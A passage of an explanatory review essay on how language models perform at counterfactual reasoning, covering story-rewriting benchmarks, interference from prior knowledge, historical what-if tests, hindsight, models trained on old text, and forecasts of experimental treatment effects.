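| Diamond (effects that meet again) | 3.8 | A storm delays the bride and the caterer, and the two delays ruin a wedding. |

What a good rewriting changes depends on the story's causal structure. If the server room had stayed cool, the website would have stayed up, but the heatwave would still have happened. In a fork, where one event causes two others, keeping the school open would not change what happened to the road.

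#### The professor and the clouds

In one of the correlated scenarios, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. On the night a rare comet is due, he drives in silence, and by the time he has set up his equipment, thick clouds hide the comet. The researchers asked models to rewrite the text as it would have been if he had listened to classical music.

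Clouds came last night, so the background conditions were the cloudy kind, and switching on the music would not have changed them. The clouds would still have come, and the professor would have missed the comet. In his record, the chance of a clear sky given music is 100 per cent, but that is a level-1 fact and the wrong one to use here. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead wrote that the sky was clear and that he had a brilliant view.

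The researchers' answer is right on any ordinary reading, because nobody who asked this question about a real evening would want to hear that a symphony had cleared the sky. Gemini's answer can still be partly defended. Perhaps the professor plays music when the forecast is good, so his playing it would be evidence of a clear night. On this reading, we imagine observing a different choice rather than imposing one. A story that opens with a strange coincidence also usually makes use of it later, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might have learned that pattern.

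A medical scenario produced a similar failure. In the original story, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. In the counterfactual, he recommends physiotherapy instead. The expected answer keeps the fracture and has puzzled staff report the matter to the medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the bone was intact and the patient had inflamed soft tissue, which made physiotherapy a sensible choice. It changed the cause of the decision to suit the new decision. The researchers imagined a user who wanted a case study to teach staff about reporting bad decisions, and this version would have been useless for that.

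#### Marking and results

For each response, Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the judge and applied whichever of five checks were relevant:

- **Unaffected events stay as they were.** The professor's clouds come under this check.
- **Affected events change.** A bartender making a Margarita knocks a green wedge of citrus to the floor. If he had been making an Old Fashioned, the wedge should be orange.
- **Connecting words fit.** The server room overheats "due to" the heatwave but stays cool "despite" it.
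- **Quantities move the right way.** If a studio had released its film online on the same day, its cinema takings should be lower.
- **Implied background facts hold.** A woman walking east across the Brooklyn Bridge has the morning sun in her face. Llama 3 moved her walk to 6 p.m. and had her facing the sunset.

A response had to pass every relevant check, so the overall score understates performance on the individual checks. A model that passed each of three checks 81 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all three in only about 53 per cent of scenarios.

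| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 48.5 |
| Phi-4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6 |

The top three models, all among the leading models of spring 2026, averaged 53.94 per cent. The gaps between them are about as large as the uncertainty in each score, so their order means little. Scores did not differ significantly between domains, with models doing about as well on stories of human behaviour as on stories of engineering. The researchers infer that missing subject knowledge wasn't the main problem.

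The most common error was changing events that the premise would not have affected. Models did worst on correlated, fork and diamond structures. GPT-5.4 Pro was better than average at leaving unaffected events alone but worse than its two main rivals with quantities. Claude was very good with quantities but had trouble keeping implied background facts unchanged. Gemini handled connecting words well but made slightly more changes to earlier events.

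### Whether CoBe's answers are right

Some of the marking is hard to accept. In one scenario, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and fractures in the forge. The researchers asked Claude to rewrite it so that the steel had not fractured. Claude wrote that the carbon content was within limits and the steel held. The expected answer is that the steel had too much carbon and was brittle but didn't fracture.

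The expected answer is correct under Pearl's theory, since intervening on an effect leaves its causes alone. But it requires the reader to imagine that an alloy with enough carbon to make it brittle somehow didn't fracture. Most people who hear "if the alloy hadn't fractured" probably wonder what would have prevented it, and an obvious answer is that it contained less carbon. The same goes for the show with bad sound and uncomfortable seats. Claude failed because it assumed the audience had an excellent time because the wiring and seats were fixed, while in the expected answer people love the show despite the bad sound and uncomfortable seats.

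Other expected answers look doubtful even under the theory. In one story, someone going to a morning ceremony at a temple hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4 Pro was asked to edit the text so that it "reflects abundant parking all morning". It had the person leave after sunrise and was marked wrong, because the researchers held that a morning ceremony requires an early start regardless of parking. But parking is the only apparent reason in the story for leaving so early, and GPT's version follows that causal link correctly. The request also doesn't mention what *would* have happened, the wording that is supposed to signal a counterfactual.

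The word "rewrite" may be part of the difficulty. CoBe's standard prompt begins "Rewrite the original text, based on what would have happened instead had", and a writer given that instruction may reasonably produce a new story in which everything makes sense. Raghavan and colleagues tried to rule out misunderstanding by phrasing each request in three ways, and scores hardly changed. But all three phrasings ask for a rewriting, so the comparison can't show whether that word causes the difficulty.

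They also checked the judge against people. Three expert raters each marked the same 100 responses from one of the models, and all three agreed on 65. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.5, which is moderate. The judge agreed with the raters' majority verdict on 77 responses. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the judge failed a response that most raters passed.

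By these figures, the raters passed 67 of the 100 responses and the judge only 48. If the judge was equally strict with the three leading models, human raters would have given them about 70 per cent instead of 54, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to chemistry and grammar that the raters didn't know, and in those cases the judge may have been right. But the raters had instructions, with an example, to fail any response that changed earlier events. People without those instructions might have been even more lenient.

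Strict marking could also explain why Gemma, a much smaller model, came within a few points of the leaders. The researchers take the narrow gap as a sign that larger models alone won't improve counterfactual reasoning much. But if good answers often fail, the scores would understate a better model's advantage. A human score would help settle this, but CoBe doesn't have one because nobody asked people to do the rewriting.

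A follow-up experiment could tell the model to change only what the music would have caused, or skip the rewriting and ask whether the clouds would still have come. CoBe does neither because it is meant to test how models handle everyday requests. Leading models would probably answer the direct question about the clouds correctly. If so, they have the causal knowledge but don't apply it when the task looks like creative writing. That would still make their judgment less useful, because people who want to know how things might have gone rarely specify which facts to keep. But it would differ from the "inherent lack of counterfactual reasoning capabilities" that Raghavan and colleagues describe.

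Researchers can also avoid disputes about the answer by using a story whose alternative branches already exist. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes 532 multiple-choice questions from videos of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game in which the player's choices lead to different scenes. The game's script and flowchart show what would have happened if, for example, a character had lied. The researchers changed the names in case models had read guides to the game. Eight models did fairly well at recognising intentions and predicting behaviour but struggled with counterfactuals and with tracing an outcome back to its cause.

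The models had to interpret video, so they may have failed in some of these cases because they did not see or hear what happened. The recorded branch is also only what the game's writers chose, so a wrong prediction about the game is not necessarily a bad judgment about people. For example, a player might expect a lie to be discovered when the writers let it succeed.

### Interference from what the model already knows

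A model that changes a story badly may be falling back on how things normally are. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested for this by altering the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They call the altered tasks "counterfactual", though these involve unfamiliar rules rather than a different past. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, because the numbers are 25 and 56 in ordinary notation, which add up to 81, or 9 × 9. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should get this right, while one that has mostly memorised sums will answer 89.

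GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. To check that the models understood the rules, the researchers asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did badly on the main task. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

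The scores are now out of date, but one of the tasks, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, is close to reasoning about stories. Models were more often right when the statements were true in the real world, and when the correct verdict matched their prior judgment of the conclusion. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, since models that did better on the ordinary tasks generally did better on the altered ones too.

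*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) examines how models handle premises that contradict what they know. To say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model must drop the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, the models scored 90 per cent or more. Other premises added something new. One said that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the models were asked whether rain improves his health. On questions of this kind they scored between 60 and 75 per cent. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, they scored about 50 per cent.

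Extra training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o to about 90 per cent on questions involving new information but barely helped on those involving contradictions. Some of the contradictory questions are odd. For example, given the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand, the model must judge whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But cacti don't thrive in excessive rain, and the premise gives no reason to give up that fact. This is Goodman's problem of which facts to keep when reasoning from a counterfactual premise. Models therefore perform at chance on such questions partly because the premises don't determine an answer.

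Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones that kept the logic intact. For example, if 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented figures also had to add up. Each question requires the same steps in the original and fictitious versions, and the text contains all the information needed, so a model that reasoned only from the text should do equally well on both.

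All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. Scores on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points, and one small model's drop reached 15.7 points on questions that required neither arithmetic nor dates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 95.67 per cent overall on real documents and 92.30 per cent on fictitious ones, so its error rate rose by more than three quarters, from 4.33 to 7.70 per cent.

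The models rarely slipped back to the real-world answers, which made up only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of their wrong answers to these reasoning questions. Familiar material apparently makes a text easier to reason about in some less direct way, but Tighidet and colleagues say they don't know how. More reasoning didn't remove the effect. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had a gap of 3.1 points between real and fictitious documents at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest.

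Invented people therefore make a test of counterfactual judgment slightly harder, as well as protecting it from contamination. The difference is only a few points, so it can't account for scores like those on CoBe. As the researchers replaced more of the details in a document, accuracy fell until about half of them were fictitious, then partly recovered as the document became wholly invented. A counterfactual about a famous event also mixes real and invented details, because it keeps most of the real record and changes the rest.

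## Alternative history over years and decades

Whether Anna and Ben would have stayed friends depends on what two people do over a few months. Historians ask larger questions, such as whether Europe would have gone to war if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo in 1914. The answer depends on half a dozen governments that kept reacting to one another, and each reaction adds uncertainty. If an outcome requires ten successive events, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the full sequence has a 35 per cent chance of happening. The same outcome could also come about by another route, so a good judge has to consider many possible histories. There is also no record of the alternative history to check the answer against.

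### Six standards for a historical what-if

Some historical counterfactuals are still better than others. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a collection of essays mostly by political scientists, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for judging them. The table applies these criteria to the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century.

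| Criterion | Applied to Fogel's claim |
|---|---|
| Clarity: say exactly what changes and what would follow | "No railways" could mean that nobody invented them or that Congress banned them. "Slightly more slowly" needs a measure and a date. |
| Logical consistency: the steps of the argument must fit each other and the premise | A theory of invention that brings cars forward should not bring railways back. |
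| Historical consistency: rewrite as little of the record as possible | Removing every railway for a century is a huge change. Removing the lines built in one decade would be a smaller one. |
| Theoretical consistency: use well-established theory | Economists expect shippers to switch to the next-cheapest transport, such as canals. |
| Statistical consistency: use well-established statistical findings | Freight rates should show that canals and wagons cost only a little more. |
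| Projectability: the same principles should hold in other cases | Regions with good waterways and few railways should have grown almost as fast as regions with many. |

The point about cars comes from the philosopher Jon Elster. Fogel had suggested that without railways, Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Elster objected that if the need for transport could produce cars 50 years early, it should have produced railways too. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks we can use a counterfactual premise without explaining how it would have come about. If a car hit a wall at 100 km/h, we can ask what would have happened at 40 km/h without explaining why the driver would have slowed down. We change the speed and keep the laws of physics the same, much as in Pearl's action step.

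This works well for a single moment but less well for a century. Something would have had to keep stopping Americans from building railways, and the effects depend on what it was. Under a legal ban, inventors might have turned to cars sooner, but they could not have done so if the country had lacked the engineering skill for railways. Virmajoki illustrates the same problem with breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, there would still have been bread.

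Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that every school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and would map out which histories are possible under each theory. If no one can do better than that, a test of language models can't compare the models' answers with a single correct history.

### WhatIfBench

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, therefore mark the explanation instead of the outcome. Their test, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions that they selected from 611 candidates on sites such as Quora and AlternateHistory. Of these, 79 concern the humanities and social sciences, mostly states, regimes and wars. Another 113 concern science and technology, and 28 combine the two. The marking has four steps:

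1. The model answers in ordinary prose.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 splits the answer into single claims and draws arrows between them, labelling each arrow as a cause, a condition, a contrast and so on.
3. For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 decides whether the answer explicitly states that link. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.
4. GPT-5.4 also marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question. The rubric score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

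The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores.

One question is what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. A model answered that the military benefit would have been modest but that women veterans with combat records would have made it harder to keep women out of the forces after 1945. It received 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for a rubric score of 50 per cent. It got the 3 because it didn't describe an earlier change in American attitudes or policy that could have put women in combat aircraft. This is the opposite of CoBe's answer key, which penalised models for changing the causes of the premise. The rubric seems right for a policy that would have needed wide support, because a country that chose to send women into combat would also have received them differently when they came home.

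| Model | Process, science (%) | Process, human subjects (%) | Rubric, science (%) | Rubric, human subjects (%) | Final, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.77 | 57.38 | 64.00 | 61.98 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.13 | 57.72 | 56.04 | 52.02 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.37 | 52.28 | 53.75 | 50.61 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.43 | 49.53 | 55.81 | 52.74 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.92 | 49.42 | 48.32 | 43.17 | 52.26 |
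| GLM-5.1 | 57.72 | 49.63 | 52.19 | 46.93 | 51.99 |

All six models had lower process scores on human subjects than on science. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling institutions and people who react to one another.

But the process score measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether its causal claims are true, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4 is instructed to approve a link only if the answer clearly states it, so a true link that the reader has to infer would fail. An absurd link would pass if the answer stated it clearly, for example that Japan would have surrendered in 1942 because its officers refused to fight women. The rubric offers some protection, because an answer with a major factual error can average at most 6 out of 10, but that is close to GPT-5.5's average of 6.3.

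The gap between subjects may therefore have more to do with how models write their answers than with what they know about history. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with two prompts designed for counterfactual reasoning. With one of them, its process score rose from 57.38 to 68.32 per cent on human subjects but fell from 72.77 to 63.98 per cent on science. The prompt can't have taught the model any history. More likely, it changed how fully the model spelled out the links in its reasoning in each subject. More careful reasoning could explain the rise on human subjects, but not the fall in science.

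As the judge, GPT-5.4 could favour answers from GPT-5.5, a model from the same family, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order, with final scores that differed by only 0.63 points on average. The final scores also correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. When people checked the arrows, they found about one in ten invalid, so an answer can lose marks for a link that isn't in its text. The human raters and the models largely agreed about how good the explanations were, but neither could check what would have happened.

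Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in weak answers, meaning those with a final score below 60. One answer can have several faults.

| Fault | GPT-5.5 (% of weak answers) | Other five models (% of weak answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal gap: a missing or unsupported link | 49.3 | 59.9–70.3 |
| Fragmentation: the chain of consequences breaks up | 42.0 | 37.0–55.3 |
| Missing mechanism: too little about how an effect comes about | 18.8 | 29.7–57.2 |
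| Rubric misalignment: the answer misses the question's specific requirements | 15.9 | 27.5–54.5 |
| Premise drift: the answer departs from the changed fact | 14.5 | 30.3–38.8 |

Premise drift is the most serious of these errors for counterfactual judgment. If the question supposes that smartphones never caught on, an answer about how people would have used their apps is no longer counterfactual. GPT-5.5 made this mistake much less often than the other models. Causal gaps are harder to interpret because they depend partly on the same strict test for explicit links as the process score.

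The results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. There is also no score for answers by historians, so it is hard to say whether 64.62 per cent is poor. The ranking of the six models closely follows a general index of AI ability (rank correlation 0.94). Newer models would therefore probably score higher, but the improvement might reflect better writing and general knowledge as much as better counterfactual judgment.

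### Hindsight

People who know how a crisis ended tend to think it was always likely to end that way, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. A language model could easily learn this bias from history books, in which historians explain at length why war came in 1914 and write much less about why it might not have. If someone asks such a model what would have happened if the Archduke had lived, it may answer that something else would have started the same war.

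One possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore what came later. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to answer as if their knowledge ended on a given date. This worked about 82.5 per cent of the time for direct facts, such as who was president, but only about 19.2 per cent of the time when a later event that the question did not mention had affected the answer. For example, a model given a cutoff at the end of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

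Reasoning models did better on these causal questions. DeepSeek R1 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51 per cent. However, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that asking a model to think step by step could lower its success rate. On a filtered set of the same questions, GPT-4o succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time with the ordinary cutoff prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced this to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because the model recalled later events while reasoning. It succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time when asked to first state its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, in a short sentence each. These results are compatible with those for R1 and o3, since GPT-4o had no special training in reasoning. With gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, the step-by-step prompt made almost no difference.

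These experiments test whether a model can set facts aside, which is not quite the same as avoiding hindsight bias. A model could correctly say that nobody in June 1914 knew a war was coming and still greatly overestimate how likely war had been. A more direct test would be to describe an invented crisis to a model twice, revealing the outcome only once, and ask each time how likely that outcome had been beforehand. Any difference between the two estimates would be the effect of knowing the outcome.

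### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a war is the surest way to keep it from knowing about the war. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. In post-training, the researchers used answers built almost entirely from words in old documents, so that the examples would not introduce modern ideas. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie as a "vintage" language model from 1930. It is larger than TypewriterLM, with 13 billion parameters and nearly five times as much training text.

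Luo and colleagues measured how badly several models predicted short descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' predictions got worse for events from around their cutoff onwards, while those of the modern Llama 3.1 8B did not. The historical models had still learned a few facts from after their cutoffs. TypewriterLM had learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library had catalogued some long-running journals under the year of their first issue. Talkie could name the American president in 1936.

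A bigger problem is that these models give few correct answers even about their own past. When Luo and colleagues asked about events before each model's cutoff, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 per cent of them, and Talkie did so for 34.5 per cent. On a common-sense test that asks how an everyday scene continues, TypewriterLM scored 36.1 per cent and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text, scored 48.8 per cent. Much of that difference came from the test's modern language, since the two scored 40.0 and 41.2 per cent on questions rewritten in older prose. But GPT-2 belongs to the generation of models that did poorly at rewriting five-sentence stories. If TypewriterLM failed to predict the First World War, the reason could be that the war was hard to foresee or that the model is weak.

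Comparisons with modern models have a similar flaw. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's moral judgments. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. The researchers can't be sure that the cutoff caused this effect, because no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. They also warn that a historical model's replies don't establish what people at the time believed.

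A family of otherwise similar models with different training cutoffs would be more useful for studying hindsight. Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues mention, comes close, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could describe the July 1914 crisis to the earliest and latest versions and ask each how likely a general war was. If the later version gave a much higher figure, hindsight would be a plausible reason, but so would real evidence about the war's causes in its training text.

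That evidence is one reason a perfectly sealed model from 1913 would not be ideal for judging counterfactuals. Abduction depends on knowing what happened. The German army's failure to take Paris in 1914 is evidence about its supply lines and French resistance, and a historian should use it when judging whether a different plan would have worked. A model from 1913 can only forecast, like someone who judges Anna's chances without having heard that the friendship ended. Models trained on old text can help show what was foreseeable, but counterfactual judgment also requires knowing the outcome without treating it as inevitable.

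### Simulated history

Researchers can also have several models act out a history instead of asking one model to explain it. The idea of rerunning history on a computer is older than language models, and Lars-Erik Cederman wrote a chapter on it in Tetlock and Belkin's book. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version with language models, which simulates the start of both world wars and a period of ancient Chinese history. Each country is an agent run by a language model, with a profile covering its leadership, armed forces, resources, past quarrels, policies and public mood. The simulation starts with a trigger such as the Archduke's murder. In each round, all the agents act at the same time, and they can send messages, form alliances, mobilise or declare war. A second agent for each country checks that its moves are allowed and make basic sense.

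To stop the models from reciting history, Hua and colleagues removed the countries' names and slightly altered the facts. In seven simulations of 1914 with GPT-4, Austria-Hungary always went to war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany always went to war with Russia. France and Germany fought in five simulations, but Britain and Germany in only one. The alliances scored 77.78 per cent for similarity to the real ones, and the declarations of war scored 54.60 per cent. The score for declarations is the number that appear in both the simulation and the historical list, divided by the number that appear in either. If each list has five declarations and they share three, the score is 3/7, or 43 per cent.

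The historical list covers the period up to 4 August 1914 but mistakenly leaves out Britain's declaration of war on Germany that day. The run in which Britain fought Germany therefore lost marks on this score, even though it was correct.

World war broke out in every run, with GPT-4 and with the weaker models. To test whether the models were remembering the real war, Hua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 108 examples from a made-up history in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war. The simulated war still broke out every time. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because GPT-3.5's wars already made little sense, and in some of them Britain fought France. Better evidence is that GPT-4 reproduced the alliances almost perfectly when it was given the real names and told to follow history, and less accurately otherwise. This suggests that it was not just reciting history in the other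 runs, though Britain is easy to recognise from a description such as an island empire with the world's strongest navy.

Even if a simulation always ends in war, we can't conclude that the war was inevitable. The countries' profiles are full of grudges and arms races, which historians chose to include because they knew what happened next. The profiles can therefore introduce hindsight even if the model retains no knowledge of the actual events. Hua and colleagues also planned runs with different triggers and national circumstances to find out which conditions lead to war, but there is no real history to compare those runs with.

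Simulations of literary history face the same difficulty. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) wants to ask what science fiction would have been without Ursula Le Guin, or how surprising Virginia Woolf was given the state of British literature in 1915. As a first step, Wilkens generated 3,800 opening chapters and compared them with published novels, using a numerical measure of similarity in content and style. Detailed prompts with invented author biographies made GPT-5's chapters more varied and closer to human fiction than a one-line request did. Telling the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 had no measurable effect, although human prize fiction hardly changed in that period either. The chapters resembled human novels in the same genre more than those in other genres. This is a reasonable check on a simulation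 of the literary world as it is, but Wilkens leaves the counterfactual experiments to future work.

Tetlock and Belkin's sixth criterion suggests checking such simulations by applying the same principles to cases with known results. The European powers also faced dangerous crises over Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912 and 1913, and none of these led to a general war. The claims about altered triggers in 1914 would deserve more attention if WarAgent produced no general war in most of these cases but still produced one in 1914. If it produced a world war in the earlier crises too, its result for 1914 would mean very little. The test would need to disguise names and details more heavily than the 1914 simulation did, since a model may have memorized these crises as well.

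Researchers could test a literary simulation in a similar way by training a model on books up to some year, having it generate the next decade's fiction, and comparing the result with the novels people actually wrote. Success would show that the model can follow a literary trend, but not that it can correctly predict how that trend would have developed without Le Guin, because the only history of science fiction available for comparison includes her. To test counterfactual judgment, researchers need cases in which someone changed one thing and recorded what happened to comparable people with and without the change, as in a randomised experiment.

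## Predicting how people respond to an intervention

Suppose a charity has two versions of a fundraising letter, one warmer than the other, and tosses a coin to decide which one each household gets. The households that get the warmer letter will be about as rich and generous as the others, because only the coin decided who got it. If 12 per cent of them donate and 9 per cent of the others do, the difference of 3 percentage points is an estimate of the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people who receive an intervention and people who do not. The experiment answers a level-2 question about what the warmer letter does.

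Randomised experiments are the best available check on whether a model can predict how people respond to a change, because researchers can compare its forecast with the measured effect. If the result was published after the model was trained, the model can't have memorised it. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a question such as what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived.

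### Simulated survey respondents

In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87). The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a much broader test in *Nature* in 2026. They gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a survey experiment, different groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, one of the messages and a survey question, and it estimated how that person would answer.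 They repeated this for a sample of hypothetical people and compared the average answers across groups. If those who read a message in favour of a carbon tax rated the tax 5.1 out of 7 on average, and those who read nothing rated it 4.8, the predicted effect would be 0.3.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study with a slightly different set of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were neither published nor posted online by the end of GPT-4's training, so memory of the results can't explain it.

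GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the model's average error is 2 points, the same as if it had predicted no effect for any message.

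The exaggeration varies in size, so halving every prediction would not correct it. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models predicted effects 2 to 10 times too large and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32 per cent of the time. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether a language model's edits could make news more acceptable across party lines. The researchers then replaced their 176 Republican participants with simulated ones, each matched to a real person on traits such as age, race and trust in the media. The edits helped with real readers, but the simulation overestimated how much.

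Some researchers therefore suggest using models only to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are less precise than they look. If a model's typical error is 2 points, its ordering of two messages half a point apart is close to a guess, though a message 8 points behind them is probably worse than both. Even an imprecise ranking can be useful, including for harmful purposes. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to discourage COVID vaccination, which doesn't require the model to write any such posts.

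GPT-4's correlations were lower on a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions together), but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason for the drop is that a model can raise its correlation across 70 separate experiments by identifying which topics people change their minds about easily. Within a megastudy, it has to distinguish between interventions that all aim at the same outcome, which is closer to what a person choosing between two courses of action needs.

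### Forecasts of unpublished field experiments

Field experiments record what people do in classrooms, shops and workplaces, sometimes months after the intervention, whereas survey experiments mostly record what people say just after reading something. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 picked the right outcome for roughly 78 per cent of a large set of published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western settings. Its training data may have included reports of some of these experiments.

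*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested language models on studies whose results first appeared in 2026. Economists often file a pre-registration, a public description of what they plan to do and measure, before they have any results. Vivalt had one language model turn these descriptions into numerical questions and another review the questions. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. Other studies concerned phone bans in schools, AI tutoring and savings in Kenya. Six models without internet access then forecast each effect, giving an average and a range. Vivalt kept only the questions that closely matched a reported result, which left 1,459 from 36 papers.

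Economists present their findings long before they publish them, so a late publication date doesn't guarantee that a result was unavailable earlier. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper with even one disclosed finding. Results from several experiments had already appeared in seminar abstracts, slides and a programme report. Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the remaining papers but some for excluded papers, so the question seems to detect remembered results. Finally, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half the sample. The models still beat the simple benchmark on the rest.

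OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the latest training cutoff, so Vivalt could test it only on papers released since May 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Always forecasting the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. When people split evenly on a yes-or-no choice, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these errors correspond to about 2.7 and 4.1 points.

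The table compares all six models on the same 862 questions by mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

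The order of the newer models means little. When Vivalt asked Claude Fable 5 the same questions again, on the larger sample that starts in February, its error fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296, a bigger change than the difference between Fable 5 and Astra in the table.

Vivalt also checked calibration, or whether the models were as confident as they should have been. Each range was meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. Five of the models' ranges did so 74.7 to 82.9 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained only 65.3 per cent of results. When a model gave a wider range, its forecast also tended to be further off. This is good evidence that models can judge how sure to be, a part of counterfactual judgment that most tests don't measure.

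The twofold exaggeration had also mostly disappeared. For the three newest models, lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. Better models may be only part of the reason. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play one respondent at a time and calculated the effect themselves, whereas Vivalt asked for the effect directly. A model asked for an effect can use its knowledge that most interventions have small effects, which it probably can't do when playing a respondent.

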